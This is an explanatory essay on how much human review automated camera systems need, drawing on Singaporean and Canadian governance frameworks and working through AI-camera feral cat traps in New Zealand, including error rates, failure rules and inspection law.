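Nobody disputes that people should decide a system's purpose, but opinions differ on which people. Green wants public approval for government algorithms, while New Zealand's biometrics code leaves the assessment to the organisation. The answers in the table partly support Green, because every visitor is exposed to the errors and the owner has months to consult visitors. A shop could at least put up a notice and invite comments before buying a system.

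A person should decide whether to add or renew a watchlist entry, because comparing faces later can't reveal that the entry was wrong. The shop can let software delete entries automatically after a year, since the worst result is that a barred customer gets in and staff have to list them again.

The same division works at other steps. Software could raise the alert threshold automatically after a run of false alerts, while only the owner could lower it. For a weapon detector, where a miss could be fatal, the owner may want to approve increases too. A car park could automatically cancel a penalty when its records show that the driver paid, but leave any decision to reject an appeal to a person.

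The value of human review varies most when officers check individual alerts, because it depends on how many alerts are wrong. When nearly all are right, as the Metropolitan Police's are, officers' time is better spent deciding whether to act than comparing the faces again. Some people would keep the comparison anyway, because it takes seconds and the rare errors affect innocent people. That is reasonable if the force takes no further action on matches its officers reject and measures how many of those matches were correct.

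The check before an action should get stricter as the action gets harder to undo. A guard could look up from the desk after an unchecked alert, but walk over only after one colleague has confirmed it. Asking a customer to leave could require two confirmations and a look at the incident record. Calling armed police needs one of the strictest checks because the caller has no control over what happens next, even though the call can feel like a precaution.

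### Published frameworks

Governments have published several schemes for deciding how much human involvement an automated decision needs. They mostly cover office decisions and software, so a camera operator has to adapt them.

The *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* from Singapore's data protection regulator, the PDPC, uses a matrix to sort decisions by the probability and severity of harm. In its example, an online shop can recommend food without human involvement because a bad recommendation does little harm and the customer decides whether to buy. A footnote adds other factors, including whether the harm is reversible, whether people can get redress, and whether human involvement is feasible or meaningful. These factors overlap with much of the four questions, but an operator who uses only the matrix would miss them. The matrix also puts harm to individuals and harm to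 the organisation on one scale, so a shop owner could easily count only the shop's losses.

The main example of what a person can add is Suade Labs, whose software analyses financial regulation. Suade keeps people in the decision partly because interpreting the results takes expert knowledge. It normally tunes its model to prefer false positives to false negatives, but some users wanted the reverse, so people can adjust it. Those users presumably bear most of the consequences of their choice, unlike a shop's visitors, who have no say in the threshold.

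The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* relies more on reversibility, sorting federal government systems into four levels whose effects range from mostly "reversible and brief" to "irreversible and perpetual". In the 2023 version, systems at the two lower levels could decide without direct human involvement, but a person had to make the final decision at the two higher levels. The government amended the directive in June 2025, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*.

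Officials find a system's level with a questionnaire, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. In the May 2026 version, questions about a decision's impact, including how reversible it is, account for at most 52 of the 169 risk points. A system with all 52 and no other points would score 31%, which is Level II. Such a system would probably gain points elsewhere, for example by using personal data, but irreversible effects alone aren't enough to put it in the top two levels. Officials who don't know an answer must choose the option with the lowest score. On risk questions, this treats the unknown as safe, so a camera operator who borrows the questionnaire should choose the highest score instead.

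The Canadian method also gives one level to a whole system. A trap that both catches and kills animals would get a single level, even though only the capture can be reversed, by reopening the door.

The Directive's ideas about later review are easier for a shop to borrow. Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive*, a draft from November 2024, calls for "timely, effective, and easy to access" ways to challenge a decision. It would also have departments record complaints and human overrides, and use them to find and correct problems. A shop could keep the same records in a notebook and use them in the same way.

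The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, from Singapore's infocomm and media regulator, IMDA, fits cameras better because it considers each action separately. It covers AI agents, which carry out tasks such as booking meetings. An agent can rebook a meeting, but can't easily take back an email to someone outside the organisation. In one arrangement, the agent needs approval only at critical steps, such as deleting a database. A shop could similarly let software raise alerts freely but require approval before anyone approaches a customer. The framework also recommends enforcing approval through the system's own controls where possible, because an agent can bypass or fail to retain a written instruction.

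### When to leave a person out

If a hotel's pool camera detects somebody lying still under the water, the alarm should sound at once, and whoever is nearest can check by looking at the water. The person could drown while the system waits a minute for a receptionist to confirm the detection, whereas a false alarm would frighten a few swimmers. An approval step would also keep the alarm silent whenever the receptionist was away from the desk.

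A reviewer can also add more errors than they remove. In the earlier cost example, an owner should send no alerts to a reviewer who is wrong half the time. IMDA warns that continuous approval work can lead to automation bias and alert fatigue. A guard who has to approve 50 trivial actions a day may approve an accusation just as quickly. Removing people from steps where mistakes are harmless can therefore improve their review of steps where mistakes do harm.

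Looking at a picture can itself harm the person in it. Suppose a care home installs bathroom cameras to detect falls. If staff check every alert on a screen, they will see undressed residents, many of whom haven't fallen. The software could instead alert a carer to knock on the door and ask, without showing anyone the picture. The carer would learn more by asking than by looking at the picture, but would make some needless trips, and an auditor would have no pictures to examine. Some families might reasonably accept a blurred outline as a compromise, while others would reasonably refuse any bathroom camera.

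### Ten traps for feral cats

Suppose a conservation group in New Zealand wants to catch feral cats, which kill native birds. It sets ten cage traps, each with a camera, a small computer and a phone link. Similar equipment already exists. Bush Heritage Australia's *AI targets feral cats* describes a soft net that captures a cat when the software recognises one, then sends an alert to a phone app. RNZ's *Predator trapping using AI* (2025) describes a technician fitting an AI camera to a live-capture cat trap.

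The trap's door closes automatically when the model recognises a cat. Closing it can't wait for approval because the cat would leave, and a person can undo it by reopening the door remotely. Killing is irreversible and can wait a few hours, so a person has to make that decision. The trap contains nothing that could kill an animal, which enforces the rule better than a software setting would.

The reviewer sees only a picture, and a pet can look exactly like a feral cat, so the reviewer should decide only whether to reopen the trap door or send somebody. The person who goes to the trap looks for a collar and scans for a microchip before deciding what to do with the animal. The cameras will also photograph walkers, so the computer deletes pictures of people without sending them.

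The ten cameras trigger 200 times a day, and four of those triggers are real targets. The model recognises 95% of the targets and wrongly flags 3% of everything else. That gives 3.8 correct alerts a day (4 × 0.95) and 5.9 false ones (196 × 0.03). About 39% of the alerts are therefore correct. At 30 seconds per picture, checking the roughly ten alerts takes about five minutes a day, while checking all 200 pictures would take 100 minutes.

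Visiting the traps takes much longer. *A Trap Monitoring System to Enhance Efficiency of Feral Cat Eradication* (Will, Hanson and colleagues, 2010) describes a project on San Nicolas Island, California, where staff monitored about 230 leg-hold traps by radio. Responding to five captures a day took about three hours of staff time, or 36 minutes each. At that rate, the New Zealand group would spend more than two hours a day on its real captures.

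Four cats a day is a lot for ten traps, and the number should fall as the project succeeds. If it drops to 0.4 a day and the cameras still trigger 200 times a day, only 6% of alerts will be correct, purely because cats are rarer. Checking would still take only about three minutes a day.

### What happens when something goes wrong?

About six doors a day will close on the wrong animal or on nothing. These mistakes are easy to undo only if somebody answers the alert, which is less likely at night. On San Nicolas, Will and colleagues found that staff took 43 minutes on average to reach animals during the day, but foxes caught after working hours waited about six hours. Injuries occurred in 7% of captures of animals other than cats. A cage should be gentler than a leg-hold trap, but a long wait can still harm an animal.

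The group therefore needs to set some rules in advance. The times here are suggestions.

| Event | What the system does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody answers an alert | Calls a deputy after 15 minutes, and after 30 stops the other traps from closing | Visit at first light, and always within 12 hours of the capture |
| The link fails | Keeps an empty trap open, and reports any trap that misses two hourly check-ins | Visit within 12 hours, assuming that an animal is inside |
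| The trap catches a protected animal | Opens the door when the reviewer says so, then sends another picture | Visit at once if the animal hasn't left or looks hurt |
| The supplier updates the model | Runs the new model without letting it control the doors | Compare the two models, then approve or reject the new one |

If nobody answers an alert, the trap door stays shut. Opening it automatically would free the cats, although it might seem kinder because about three in five alerts are false. It could also be illegal in some places. Natural England's *Licence to trap stoats to conserve wild birds (GL38)* (2026), for example, prohibits trappers from releasing invasive non-native animals. Keeping the door shut is acceptable only because somebody has to visit by a fixed time. Stopping the other traps prevents more animals from being caught while nobody is responding.

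The group could make an exception if a second picture clearly shows a kiwi and the law allows automatic release. If the model is wrong, a cat goes free, and the group may catch it another night.

To handle link failures, MPI's *Remote monitoring of live capture traps for vertebrates* (2020), guidance from New Zealand's primary industries ministry, recommends that each trap regularly confirm it is still open and that people assume a silent trap has caught something. On San Nicolas, open traps sent a signal every four hours and sprung ones every half hour, and staff checked any trap that had been silent for 12 hours. Will and colleagues didn't want to rely on silence alone because they had hundreds of traps and had to reach captured animals before fixing broken equipment, but a group with ten traps can visit every silent one.

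A trap can also send normal signals while an animal is inside. The San Nicolas project recorded nine monitor failures, four of which led to an animal's injury or death. Six of the nine had causes such as a string breaking before it pulled out a magnet, which would have left the transmitter reporting an open trap. Each check-in should therefore include a new picture of the cage, and a person should look at a picture from every trap each morning and evening. Most of the failures happened during a three-week trial when staff still visited the traps daily, which is a good reason for a new project to start with daily visits too.

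When the trap catches a protected animal, the reviewer opens the door and checks in the next picture that the animal has gone. If the reviewer isn't sure what the animal is, somebody goes to look. A trap that catches protected animals twice in a week should stay open until the group has moved it or changed its threshold.

A new model could make mistakes that the old one didn't, even if it is more accurate overall. In two weeks, the cameras would produce 2,800 pictures for comparison. If the models disagreed on 3% of them, a person could check all 84 disagreements in 42 minutes. But the cameras might not photograph a kiwi in those two weeks, so the group should also test the new model on stored pictures of protected animals. It should also set the threshold again, and keep the old version in case the new one does badly.

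### How often must someone visit the traps?

The law on inspections limits how much work the cameras can save. Under New Zealand's *Animal Welfare Act 1999*, somebody must normally inspect a live-capture trap every day, within 12 hours after sunrise. If a reliable electronic system promptly reports captures, the person who set the trap has 24 hours from each capture to have the trap inspected. The ten traps should qualify while the system works, so an empty trap wouldn't need a daily visit. If the link often fails, the system may no longer count as reliable, and the daily rule would apply again. A person who fails to remove, care for or kill a trapped animal as the law requires can be fined up to NZ$5,000, and a company up to NZ$25,000.

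Rules in England and Wales can be stricter. The Natural England licence for trapping stoats requires a physical inspection of live-capture traps at least every 25 hours, with no exception for electronic monitoring. Natural Resources Wales' *General Licence 016*, which covers trapping birds, requires at least two inspections a day. A group that copied the New Zealand design under either licence would still have to inspect its traps on schedule, although it could use the cameras to decide which traps to visit first.

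Meeting the legal limit may not be enough to protect the animals. SPCA New Zealand's *Trapping* supports capture alerts and says people without them should visit their traps more often than the law requires, depending on factors such as the weather and the species. The group's 12-hour limit is half the legal maximum for monitored traps, which leaves time for delays such as a flat tyre or a flooded track.

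MPI also recommends making one person responsible for knowing the state of every trap, with a way to pass the job on immediately. Enough trained people must be available to visit all the traps in time if the system fails completely or every trap catches something. One person and a deputy can manage that for ten traps close together.

### A thousand traps, or traps that kill

With 1,000 traps and the same rates, the system would raise about 970 alerts a day. Checking them would take about eight hours, a full-time job that the group would have to divide into shifts to cover the night. Visiting the 380 real captures a day, at 36 minutes each, would take 228 hours, the work of more than 28 people on eight-hour shifts. Checking pictures would be only about 3% of the total, so removing the reviewer would save very little. To save labour, a large project would have to avoid the visits, most obviously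 by letting the trap kill the animal.

Such traps exist for smaller predators. Predator Free NZ's *Next-gen traps built for NZ's toughest terrain* describes the AT520-AI, a self-resetting trap that triggers only for target species. Haydn Steel, operations manager at its maker, NZ Auto Traps, told RNZ (2025) that the cost per hectare must fall a long way for New Zealand to meet its goal of removing introduced predators by 2050. In enclosure tests with kea, a native parrot, the software gave a couple of thousand pictures a 0% chance of showing a target. On Waiheke Island, similar traps first spent several months collecting data on local wildlife. In Predator Free NZ's *Can AI help catch the last stoat?*, the manager of the island's stoat project says the software never mistook a protected bird, such as a weka, for a target.

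Supporters can also point out that ordinary kill traps have no camera and kill whatever sets them off. The Natural England licence allows several such traps and sets no inspection interval for them. A trap that recognises its target should kill fewer of the wrong animals than these traps do, but only if people put the new traps where they would have put the old ones. NZ Auto Traps was testing its software so that it could use the traps in kea habitat, where a mistake would be much more serious.

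The kea test can't rule out a harmful error rate. Even if the system makes no mistakes on 2,000 independent pictures, its true error rate could be as high as about 0.15%. If a kea visited each of 100 traps once a day, that rate would mean about 55 dead kea a year. The real rate may be far lower, but many of the test pictures probably showed the same few birds, so they are weaker evidence than pictures of 2,000 different kea. A trap that resets itself could also repeat a mistake until somebody noticed, and on Waiheke staff may visit only once a fortnight. If the trap sends a picture of every kill, a person can review the pictures daily and switch the trap off after the first mistake.

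Where the model couldn't confuse any protected animals with rats or possums, it seems reasonable to let the trap kill these pests and have a person review the pictures afterwards. In kea habitat, a cage is safer until much larger tests show that mistakes are extremely rare. Near houses, feral cats should be caught in cages however accurate the software becomes, because a camera can't read a microchip.
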